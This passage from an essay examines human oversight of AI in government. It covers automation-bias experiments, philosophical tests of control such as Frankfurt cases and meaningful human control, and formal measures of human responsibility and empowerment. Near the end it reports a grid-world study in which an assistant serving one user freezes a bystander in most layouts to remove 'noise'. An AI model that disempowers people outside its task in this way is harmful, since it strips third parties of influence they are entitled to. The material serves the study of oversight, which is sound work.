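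Some participants who followed the generic AI may also have had a good reason. Gaudeul and colleagues paid them according to how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic AI predicted performance better than the fair one (91% accuracy against 85% in the hiring task). In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An official under pressure to meet a target might well put the target first too.

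Advice may have more influence when the official has little else to base a decision on. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an American experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and the participants' choices tended to reproduce the racial bias in the AI's suggestions. This is worrying for government because discretion matters most in borderline cases, where the file does not favour either decision.

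### Language models in hospitals and courts

The clearest numbers on how bad advice from a language model affects decisions come from a study of doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got the unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. If the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the other three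 by an average of about 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI, so the score gap between physicians given bad advice and those given good advice overstates the effect of deference. A physician who ignored ChatGPT would also have scored lower than one who received good advice and used it. The trial does show that physicians who had training and could choose whether to use ChatGPT still did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI.

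Evidence from courts is less alarming. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that decision aids have had modest or no effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, although the Kentucky bail law changed many decisions. Most of those aids gave scores, whereas language models help write the decision itself. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a study of one such model in Pakistan's trial courts.

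Researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and case law, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Courts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly.

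It is less clear how much the judges relied on the assistant. According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges asked it to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own in only about a fifth of requests. The specific training moved judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take a lot of checking, and towards improving and summarising text. Mehmood and colleagues think this kind of use is more likely to preserve judges' control. That seems right for polishing a judge's own text, but a summary determines which parts of a document the judge reads. Like Niu's incident counts, the fall in appeals is ambiguous, because it could come from better judgments or from judgments that were only better written.

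### Explanations, warnings and judging first

An explanation beside each recommendation may not make officials more critical, though agencies often hope it will. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites an analysis by Stanford researchers which found that explanations help only in some conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to scrutinise the output. A list of the eight documents behind the housing letter wouldn't meet the first condition, since the official would still have to read the other 132 to find the phone note.

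The European professionals saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these users followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. Because everyone with an AI saw explanations, the experiment can't show whether people would have relied on the AI more without them.

A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light for each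 recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The rating for each case was an average from three other language models, so the physicians received a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. The researchers had planted the errors, and other models could plausibly detect them. But other models may share ChatGPT's own mistakes, in which case the light would be green. Three more models would not help the housing official if they were all given the same eight documents.

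Reducing reliance is only useful if people can tell good advice from bad. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* uses the hypothetical example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If their errors are independent, then in 100 cases the system alone will be right in 18 and the doctor alone in 8. A doctor who can't tell these cases apart will do better by deferring to the system. Traffic lights are therefore more promising than general scepticism, since they show people where to be sceptical.

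Another approach is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Ji lists these "cognitive forcing functions" among the interface designs that researchers have tried in order to reduce overreliance. For example, an official could be required to record a provisional decision before the recommendation appears. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment that used this sequence. Its 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI sources, participants gave their own first forecast roughly a third of the weight. Someone who first forecast 60 and then received 90 from both sources would end up at about 80.

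A third is well above zero, but the experiment doesn't show that judging first caused it, since every participant made an initial forecast. A larger share also isn't always better, because holding on to a poor first guess makes the final forecast worse when the advice is accurate.

Deciding before seeing the software's draft may matter more over time. Spatola cites earlier research in which people relied more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate, and then missed even obvious errors when the system began to make them. Regular practice at deciding unaided might slow this decline in scrutiny. It would also use up much of the time that the software saves, so an agency would probably have to reserve it for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones. Officials would also need the whole file in those cases. If the housing official writes down her provisional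 decision after reading only the eight retrieved documents, she will probably decide that the tenant has to pay, and the draft will then appear to confirm her decision.

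## Philosophical tests of whether a person is in control

A housing official who signs a letter after seeing eight of 140 documents has authority over the case and uses some judgement. Whether she controls the decision depends partly on what "control" means. Philosophers worked on that question long before governments had software, mostly to decide when people are responsible for their actions.

Their answers are easier to compare on a fixed set of cases. Suppose four officials work for different health authorities, and in each one software selects a village clinic for closure.

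Ada reads the proposal, checks the patient numbers and travel times, agrees and signs. If she had refused, the clinic would have stayed open.

Ben signs without reading the proposal. His refusal would also have kept the clinic open.

Cleo checks as carefully as Ada, agrees and signs. She doesn't know that her managers have set the software to reverse any refusal overnight.

Dev never sees a proposal and can't veto a closure. Last year he chose the software's objective, a weighted sum of travel times and running costs, and his authority closes whichever clinics the software selects.

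All four clinics close. On paper, Ada, Ben and Cleo have done exactly the same thing.

### Could they have done otherwise?

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, examines the principle of alternate possibilities, under which a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Ada and Ben could have kept their clinics open. Dev could have too, in a looser sense, because giving travel times more weight might have spared the village, though he would have had to run the software to find out. Cleo could have refused to sign, but her clinic would have closed anyway.

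Frankfurt thinks the principle is false. He imagines a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with terrible consequences if he doesn't do it. Jones isn't responsible if he panics, forgets his reasons and acts only out of fear, but he is responsible if he acts only on his original reasons, even though he would have given in to the threat. Frankfurt admits that it may be very hard for anyone to know which happened. The Kentucky bail records raise the same difficulty, since judges might have followed the legislature's recommendation out of respect or out of fear.

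A threatened man could still defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt adds a character, Black, who removes even that option. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can tell, perhaps from a twitch in his face, what he is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will use a potion or hypnosis to make him decide for it. But Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that although Jones had no alternative, he is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black's presence made no difference to what happened.

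Cleo's case has much the same structure. Without the reversal, she would have read the same file, reasoned in the same way and signed. If she failed to notice that the next clinic has no wheelchair access, she can't excuse herself by pointing to a software setting she had never heard of.

Unlike Jones, Cleo can refuse, although the software would undo her refusal. (A closer copy of Black would be software that detected signs of doubt and then showed her false patient numbers until she agreed.) This difference protects her case from two objections to Frankfurt's. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the first, which is that Jones still has a "flicker" of an alternative, since he might or might not show the sign that Black is waiting for. Frankfurt answers that such a sign is not a morally significant action. Cleo's refusal would have been one, and a later inquiry could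 have used it. The second objection comes from Alvarez, who argues in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’* that nothing could cause a person to perform an action they can't avoid, given what it means to act. Even if Alvarez is right, Cleo's case is unaffected, because the software can close the clinic without making her act.

Some philosophers argue that Jones could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fara, Smith and Vihvelin reach this conclusion because they judge a person's abilities by what the person would do if nothing interfered. Cleo passes this test as easily as Ada. But that is little help to the village, because something will interfere every time Cleo refuses.

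### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza drew on Frankfurt's cases to distinguish two kinds of control. A person has regulative control if they can bring about something else, and guidance control if they act from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Jones has only guidance control, and Fischer and Ravizza argue that this is the kind responsibility requires.

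Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out the two conditions. The process must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with agoraphobia who sees somebody in need of help in the street, but can't make himself go outside, recognises the reason without being able to act on it. An official who is too frightened of her manager ever to refuse a proposal may be in a similar state. (How broad is "broad enough" is left open, which is one reason to want numerical measures of influence.)

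The person must also have taken responsibility for the process. She has to see, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for them. Brainwashing and subliminal persuasion fail this condition. Tossing a coin can meet it, because someone who knowingly settles an important matter that way has to answer for the result.

Ada and Cleo decide by the same process. Each would have noticed and refused if the next clinic had been two hours away. The software responds to a refusal only after Cleo has made it, so its response is not part of how Cleo decides. Both therefore have guidance control, but only Ada also has regulative control over the clinic.

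Ben has regulative control, but he has no guidance control at the moment of signing because he would have signed anything. He is still responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by the time he crashes, but he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Ben likewise chose not to read the file, so he cannot blame the software.

Dev has guidance control over his choice of objective. It's less clear that he has it over the closure of this clinic, which he never considered. That depends on whether the software counts as part of the process by which he decides.

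### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed a theory of meaningful human control over weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. The two philosophers treated the machine as part of the process through which people decide and act, and adapted the two conditions for guidance control to the people and the machine together.

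Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, however many layers of software lie between the people and the result. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its answers were good, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that closes clinics with few appointments could fail in the same way if one clinic's appointments fell because the bus stopped running.

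Ownership becomes *tracing*, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible. Suppose a vendor knows that the travel times ignore winter road closures, but assumes that the authority's director will answer for any decision. The director accepts that responsibility but believes the travel times are accurate. The tracing condition is not met, because neither person satisfies both parts of it, even though together they have the required knowledge and responsibility.

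Tracking is a property of the whole arrangement. Ada can supply a reason that the software misses. Ben supplies nothing, so tracking in his authority depends entirely on the software. The same is true in Cleo's authority, unless somebody reads the refusals that the software reverses. Dev's authority tracks his reasons only as far as they can be expressed as travel times and running costs. If he also cares about dementia patients losing a nurse they recognise, the software won't respond to that.

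Cleo's authority may still pass the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human, but they can be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers rather than the operator's. A self-driving car, for instance, should obey the public rules of the road and possibly not its driver's interpretation of them. If legislators want the same criteria to apply everywhere, and reviewers tend to spare the clinics near their homes, then automatically reversing the reviewers' refusals makes the system track the legislators' reasons better. A system can therefore satisfy tracking even when the final reviewer has no alternative.

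*Human-controllable AI* uses the phrase "meaningful human control" for a standard that Cleo's authority would fail. On this view, if a doctor disputes a system's diagnosis, the doctor's revision must take effect, and an algorithm that overrules human changes defeats the purpose. A government that promises meaningful human control should say which standard it means.

Ada and Dev can each satisfy tracing if they understand their systems well enough. Cleo can't, because she is wrong about what the system does with her answer, so tracing has to rely on the managers who set up the reversal. Ben may be "in a position to understand" because he has the file in front of him, and on a literal reading that is enough. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require someone who is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and Ben doesn't seem very motivated.

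### Whose reasons count

A system under meaningful human control can do terrible things. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. The weapon tracks her reasons and the attack traces to her, so the theory counts her as in control. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could be in control of a crime. But the theory then needs a separate account of whose reasons a system should track, and people in government often disagree about that.

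*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) raises a further problem about responsibility, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains and tries to answer. Veluwenkamp thinks a system should track normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they move anybody. A minister's wish to save clinics in marginal constituencies may motivate the minister without being a good reason. But some normative reasons belong to nobody in particular. For example, 300 patients can't reach another clinic, which gives Ada, Dev, the minister and everyone else a reason to keep this one open. If the software responds to that reason, we can't tell from this whose reason it is tracking, and so we can't tell who is responsible.

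Baum and colleagues reply that people have reasons through their roles. A supervisor has reasons to make time for her students that a stranger lacks, and a health minister has a similar duty towards patients. On this account, a system that tracks the reasons attached to a role makes the person in that role responsible. The reply works fairly well for government, where statutes and job descriptions define many roles. It works less well when roles conflict. Cleo's job may be to protect patients and Dev's to protect the budget, and tracking both sets of reasons doesn't establish whose should prevail.

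Baum and colleagues also point out that a system can respond well to the reasons in each case and still miss a larger one. They imagine an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is sensible, but over a week most of them fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and the head would be appalled to learn this. Ada could likewise check every closure properly and find after two years that a whole valley has no clinic.

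Dev is better placed to prevent this if he reviews the pattern of closures and revises the objective. Baum and colleagues argue that people who set a system's terms in advance owe an explanation for what it does, even when they are not at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. Dev would therefore owe an explanation for the closure even if he had never heard of the village.

For reviewers, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. Ben had plenty of both, while Cleo had authority on paper but could not have saved the clinic. This doesn't contradict Frankfurt if we separate what she did from what she failed to prevent. She can be blamed for approving a bad closure, but it would be unfair to blame her for not stopping it.

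### Goals, gates and switches

Two proposals from 2026 start from what a person can bring about. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A foregone conclusion will happen without any action, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise, even though it reliably gets the sunrise it wants. People don't control whether they win the lottery either, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

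By this definition Cleo has no control over the clinic. If she wants to close it, it will close regardless of what she does, and if she wants to keep it open, she can't. Ada can achieve either goal. Ben seems able to as well, but Chin and colleagues also require a working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Ben can intervene, but he senses nothing, so he isn't in control while he works like this. Dev has no control over any particular clinic, but he may well have control over average travel times across the region, as long as he can keep changing the objective.

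Chin and colleagues accept such split verdicts because they hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They leave the meanings of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. That makes the definition flexible, but it also means an official can meet it by wanting less. If Cleo's only remaining goal is to clear her queue by Friday, she counts as being in control with respect to that goal.

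Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop, who is a necessary link in a decision (a "gate"), from a human on the loop, who can correct it (a "switch").

Ada and Ben are both gates. Baum and Laux count anyone whose signature is required as a gate, however routine the signing is, but they stress that a gate who rubber-stamps everything provides no oversight. Cleo is a gate only if the software waits for her answer, and even then the clinic closes whichever answer she gives. If the software would close the clinic without her answer, she is neither a gate nor a switch. Dev fits a type that Baum and Laux call anticipatory, because he corrects the process by setting its limits beforehand. He must also be able to inspect the results and revise the limits, or he was only one of the designers.

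Baum and Laux assign real oversight to the switch, a role that requires preparation and the ability to intervene. This seems hard on Ada, the most useful of the four reviewers. They allow the same person to also act to keep the process running, but warn that she may then find it hard to judge that process from outside. An overseer who watches attentively but never steps in doesn't change any decisions, though she would have stopped a bad one. Black is in the same position with respect to Jones, as are Cleo's managers with respect to Cleo.

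### Danaher's argument about algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, even if the decisions are good ones.

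Danaher illustrates the second premise with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space. The method wastes less and the staff know its purpose, but none of them could find a particular book without the software. People in Dev's region might similarly know that the objective combines travel times and costs, but be unable to work out why their clinic closed and the one in the next valley didn't.

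Danaher doubts that having a person review the decisions is enough. Some systems are too complex to review, and where review is possible, citizens and courts would need specialists to tell them what the software had done, so rule by experts would replace rule by algorithm. Ada's case shows a mild form of this problem. She can tell the villagers why she agreed and they can try to change her mind, but they rely on her to understand the proposal. Ben has no reasons to give them. Cleo has good reasons and will listen, but the villagers gain nothing by persuading her. Dev gives them a say only if they can influence the objective.

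Danaher takes the benefits of algorithms seriously, including better detection of tax evasion and possibly less biased decisions, and doesn't recommend simply resisting them. One objection to his argument is that people only need to know roughly what a system is for. Danaher answers that a state that coerces its citizens owes them more, because treating them as equals means letting them scrutinise the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail. Another objection is that citizens already depend on experts. Danaher agrees, but sees this as a compromise to improve on where possible. This second answer seems weaker when algorithms are compared with real bureaucracies. When Boston's housing clerks mislaid applicants' files, the applicants could neither understand nor influence how their cases were handled.

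*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of obligations to the public. For example, if the villagers can't appeal because nobody can state the grounds for the closure, their inability to appeal is what makes the decision illegitimate. This correction is useful because it directs attention to particular rights that a government could restore. It may not satisfy Danaher, who treats participation and understanding as requirements of legitimacy in themselves.

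Danaher also considers giving every citizen an AI assistant to explain the algorithms that affect them. One doubt was that companies and governments would hold the data, and another was that citizens would depend on whoever built the assistant. Such assistants are now common. An authority could deal with the first doubt by publishing its model and data, but citizens would still depend on the assistant's builder.

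### Responsibility and authority

These tests give opposite results for Ben, who could have saved his clinic but gave it no thought, and Cleo, who thought carefully but could not have changed anything.

Guidance control and tracing are the better tests of responsibility, because praise and blame depend on how a person actually came to act. Black never interferes, so he is irrelevant to what Jones deserves. The reversal is likewise irrelevant to whether Cleo judged the closure well. Tracing is also needed because it covers people who made their choices earlier, such as Dev, Ben on the day he stopped reading files, and the managers who set up the reversal.

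Political authority has to cover disagreements that haven't happened yet. A right to decide matters most when the official, or the voters behind her, want something other than what the software proposes. Black matters here because he gets his way whatever Jones decides. He resembles the gentle master in Philip Pettit's account of freedom. So the better tests of authority are regulative control, the power to act as a switch, and the ability to attain goals that aren't already certain to be met. Danaher also requires that the people subject to a decision be able to understand it and take part.

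Not every reviewer has to pass the tests of authority. An elected council could openly decide that reviewers only give advice, and keep the power to change the system's objective. The problem in Cleo's case is that the law gives her the decision, but her managers have quietly taken it away. The tracking test can't detect this, because the system may be faithfully following somebody's reasons.

Suppose a new government is elected on a promise to keep village clinics open. Ada can carry out the policy the next morning, and so can Ben once he starts reading the proposals. Dev can change the weights, if he still has the right to, and see which clinics the software selects next. Cleo will refuse closure after closure for good reasons, but clinics will keep closing until somebody finds the software setting that causes the closures.

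## Measuring how much the outcome depends on the person

The four officials who closed their clinics were easy to tell apart, because the example stated who had read the proposal and whose refusal would count. A real agency mostly knows what the software recommended, what the official decided and what happened next. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate from information like this how much the outcome depends on the person. These methods measure different things, so an official can get the top score on one and zero on another.

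### The uncertainty that the software leaves

The measure that Douer and Meyer (2018) propose in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* uses entropy, which is how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and a coin with two heads has none. If an office refuses 30% of applications, the next decision has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so it is slightly easier to guess than a coin toss. In general, if the possible results have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

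$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Now suppose an observer learns everything about the software's part in a case. Some uncertainty about the result may remain, because the official might do something else. Douer and Meyer divide the remaining uncertainty by the original uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{Resp}(Z)=\frac{H(Z\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_m,Y_a,Y_s)}{H(Z)}.$$

Here $Z$ is the action finally taken, $Y_1$ to $Y_m$ are the facts the software collected, $Y_a$ is its analysis of them and $Y_s$ is the action it selected. The vertical bar means "once these are known". The score is 0 if the software's variables fully determine the final action and 1 if they give no information about it. Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility, meaning a person's contribution to the outcome, as distinct from blame.

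Suppose software recommends refusing 30% of benefit applications, and an observer can see the recommendation but nothing else about each case. An official who departs from the recommendation at random in 1% of cases will refuse 30.4% of applications, so before the observer sees the recommendation, the decision has an entropy of about 0.886 bits. Afterwards, the observer is uncertain only about whether the official departed from it, and the entropy falls to 0.081 bits. The official's score is the share that remains, $0.081/0.886$, or about 0.09. An official who departs at random in 20% of cases refuses 38% of applications and scores $0.722/0.958$, or about 0.75. The recommendation still stands in four out of five of her cases, so this score doesn't mean that she decides three-quarters of them.

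The gap can be wider in practice. The Swedish caseworkers and the American bail judges followed their algorithms more than 80% of the time, but a rough calculation from their published override rates gives both groups a score of about 0.9. One reason is that officials in both countries rejected the rarer recommendation so often that its result was about as uncertain as a coin toss. These scores are probably too high. The full formula also accounts for the facts and risk scores inside the software, which might explain some of the overrides. Douer and Meyer also assume that all the remaining uncertainty comes from the person, so if a jobseeker misses a course because it is full, the formula attributes that outcome to the caseworker.

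A more basic flaw is that the measure counts any variation the software doesn't explain, whether it comes from good judgement, prejudice or a misclick. An official who ignores the file and tosses a coin will score 1, because the recommendation doesn't predict how the coin will land. An official who checks every case carefully and always agrees will score 0, the same as one who accepts every recommendation without opening a file.

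The score also depends on which result the agency puts into the formula. Cleo, whose refusals the software reverses, could score high if the formula uses her signatures and zero if it uses the outcomes. In Douer and Meyer's example, a weapon system, the two are the same because the system always carries out the human's choice.

### How large the score should be

A low score isn't always bad, because a person with poor information should usually follow good advice. In the weapon example, software and a human operator each have some information about whether an object is a target, and the operator makes the final choice. Douer and Meyer calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. If the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score falls below 0.2. When it is more than three times as good, the score is close to zero,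 even though the operator can overrule the software every time. If time pressure is ignored, the score is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it.

The score should rise if the operator and the software's designers disagree about which errors are worse. If the software is three times as good as the operator, the score is below 0.1 when the operator and designers agree, but reaches 0.4 to 0.5 when their thresholds for attacking differ more than tenfold. So an official who rejects the software's objective may have good reason to depart from its recommendations even if its predictions are better than hers.

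Douer and Meyer (2019) tested these predictions on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The students played quality-control workers who accepted or rejected items based on the length of a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, and a red or green light showed the software's recommendation. The rectangles were harder to judge for half the students, and every student used both a good system and a poor one.

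Students with the easier rectangles scored 0.85 with the poor system, where a rational person was predicted to score 0.87, and 0.60 with the good system, against a predicted 0.47. Students with the harder rectangles scored 0.77 with the poor system, against a predicted 0.69, and 0.46 with the good system, against 0.12. In that last case, the students had nearly four times as much influence on the outcome as a rational person would have had. They relied too much on their own eyes and would have made better decisions by looking only at the light.

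An inquiry into one bad decision needs a different measure, because entropy describes a pattern of results and a single case has only one result. Even with many cases, the entropy score is unreliable if the official was learning the job or getting tired. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single cases. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision, and the second is how reasonable the action was given that information.

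In one example, a warning system's alert implies a 72% chance that something is wrong, while the operator's own reading implies 1%. Combining the two properly gives 8%, which is much closer to the operator's figure, so the operator contributed 79% of the information by the formula used in the example. The operator ignores the alert, which turns out to be right. The decision still receives the highest score for reasonableness, because ignoring the alert had the higher expected value at the time.

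This partly corrects how the careful official who always agrees is treated. If her own reading of the file leads to the same estimate as the software's, her share is a half instead of zero. But Douer and Meyer calculate the estimate a rational person would have made, since records usually show what someone did and not what they believed. A colleague who didn't read the same file would get the same share unless somebody could prove she hadn't read it.

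### What a person's actions could change

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures what a person could do instead of what they usually do. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world. In symbols, it is

$$\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S)-H(S\mid A)\big],$$

where $A$ is the action, $S$ is the later state and the maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions.

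Suppose an official can choose "approve" or "refuse" on her screen. If the options lead to different results, someone who sees the result can tell which one she chose. If she chooses each half the time, the result gives one bit of information about her choice, the most possible with two options. This maximum is her empowerment. If both options lead to the same result, seeing it reveals nothing about her choice and her empowerment is zero. If managers secretly reverse half of her refusals at random, her empowerment is about 0.32 bits, a loss of about two-thirds.

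The official who always agrees now scores one bit, as long as her refusal would take effect. The official who never reads anything also scores one bit, because the measure doesn't account for whether a person knows enough to use the options.

Empowerment can also measure a system's effect on people it isn't serving. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that helps one user to reach goals in a 5-by-5 grid of walls and movable boxes. A bystander in the same grid has other goals, which the assistant ignores. The researchers estimated how much information the bystander's moves carried about the state of the grid three steps later, and added this up over an episode. The estimate uses the moves the bystander would make, rather than those that would convey the most information. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if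 the total was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

The researchers generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained some assistants of each kind to maximise the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: maximising the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring the user's goal |
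|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost influence in 96% of layouts when the assistant inferred the user's goal and could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other training method assumed that the bystander would move at random, which gave the assistant less reason to interfere.

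Some bystanders lost out without any interference from the assistant. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. A district official could similarly keep her power to redeploy ambulances but have none available because a regional plan had already used every spare one.

The percentages count layouts in which influence fell at all, so they don't show how large the loss was. They also depend on the baseline, because an assistant that moves boxes at random will sometimes free a trapped bystander. The simulated bystanders never learned to work around the assistant, though real people might. Training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment helped in about half of the affected layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user then reached fewer goals.

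### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that empowerment has no clear connection with getting what one wants. They start from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal $g$, let $C_g$ be the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, with a deduction for delay. Their measure of individual power is

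$$I=\log_2\sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that favours reliable results, and they argue for $\zeta=2$. A director who can be sure of getting whichever of four plans she wants has $\log_2 4=2$ bits of power. If she could be sure of only two plans, she would have one bit. If she had an even chance of getting each of the four, the sum would be $4\times\tfrac14=1$ and her power would be zero bits. That seems harsh, but Heitzig and Potham deliberately rank a few dependable options above many doubtful ones.

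The chances come from a model of how the person would behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a housing official wants to excuse tenants who reported a move, but the software hides the document that proves they did. Her two options still lead to different results, so she keeps her one bit of empowerment. But she will often choose the wrong option, so her power to reach her goal falls. This measure therefore handles selected information much better than empowerment does, though someone has to supply the list of goals and a believable model of the official.

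Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) connect the two measures in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They add a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn from the course of events about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove that

$$B\le\text{goal revelation}\le\text{empowerment},$$

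where $B$ is a minimum that they calculate from goal-based power. (The full result has another term between the last two.) If there are $N$ possible goals and the person would reach them with an average chance of $c$, then, in the simplest version with $\zeta=1$ and no deduction for delay,

$$B=\log_2 N-h(1-c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of an event that has probability $x$. The minimum is zero if $c$ is no better than guessing, at $1/N$ or less. With two goals and a 90% chance of reaching either, $B$ is about 0.53 bits.

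If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can guess what they wanted from what they got, and that evidence can only have come from their actions. But the minimum holds only if every goal on the list is equally likely, no course of events satisfies two of them, none is certain from the start, and the person keeps the same goal for the whole period.

The result doesn't work in reverse. In one of the paper's examples, a person has three turns, and on each can flip one of seven switches or do nothing. That gives $8\times8\times8$ possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, but none of the switches affects any of the person's four possible goals. Another interface lets the person reach all four goals but has only 3.7 bits. An agency that maximised empowerment would choose the useless switches. Officials might recognise this problem in software that lets them change dozens of display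 settings but not the result.

In a second example, a person can pursue either of two goals, each with a 90% chance of success. The results are then swapped, so that pursuing either goal produces the result meant for the other. An observer can still learn as much about what the person wanted (0.9 bits), but the person never gets it. An official with only two buttons would soon notice the swap, but one setting weights in a large planning model might take years. Even in random simulations without these two faults, the same situation scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation only 58% of the time.

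Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a minimum for goal revelation that an agency could estimate from logs. The formula allows for one result satisfying several goals. It uses the share of cases in which people got what they were pursuing and the average number of goals that each result satisfied. The agency would have to record what each official wanted, and the formula applies only if all goals are equally likely, which is unrealistic in most offices. For example, if an official wants to close 95% of the clinics that the software proposes, and the software closes all of them whatever she does, she gets what she wants 95% of the time. The formula would put goal revelation at 0.71 bits or more, but the true figure is zero because the result is always the same.

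### What records can show

If an agency logs each recommendation, decision and outcome, it can calculate Douer and Meyer's score and count how many recommendations were overridden and how many of those overrides were later reversed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking the reasons for rejections and the time staff spend on reviews. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, so someone also has to review individual cases.

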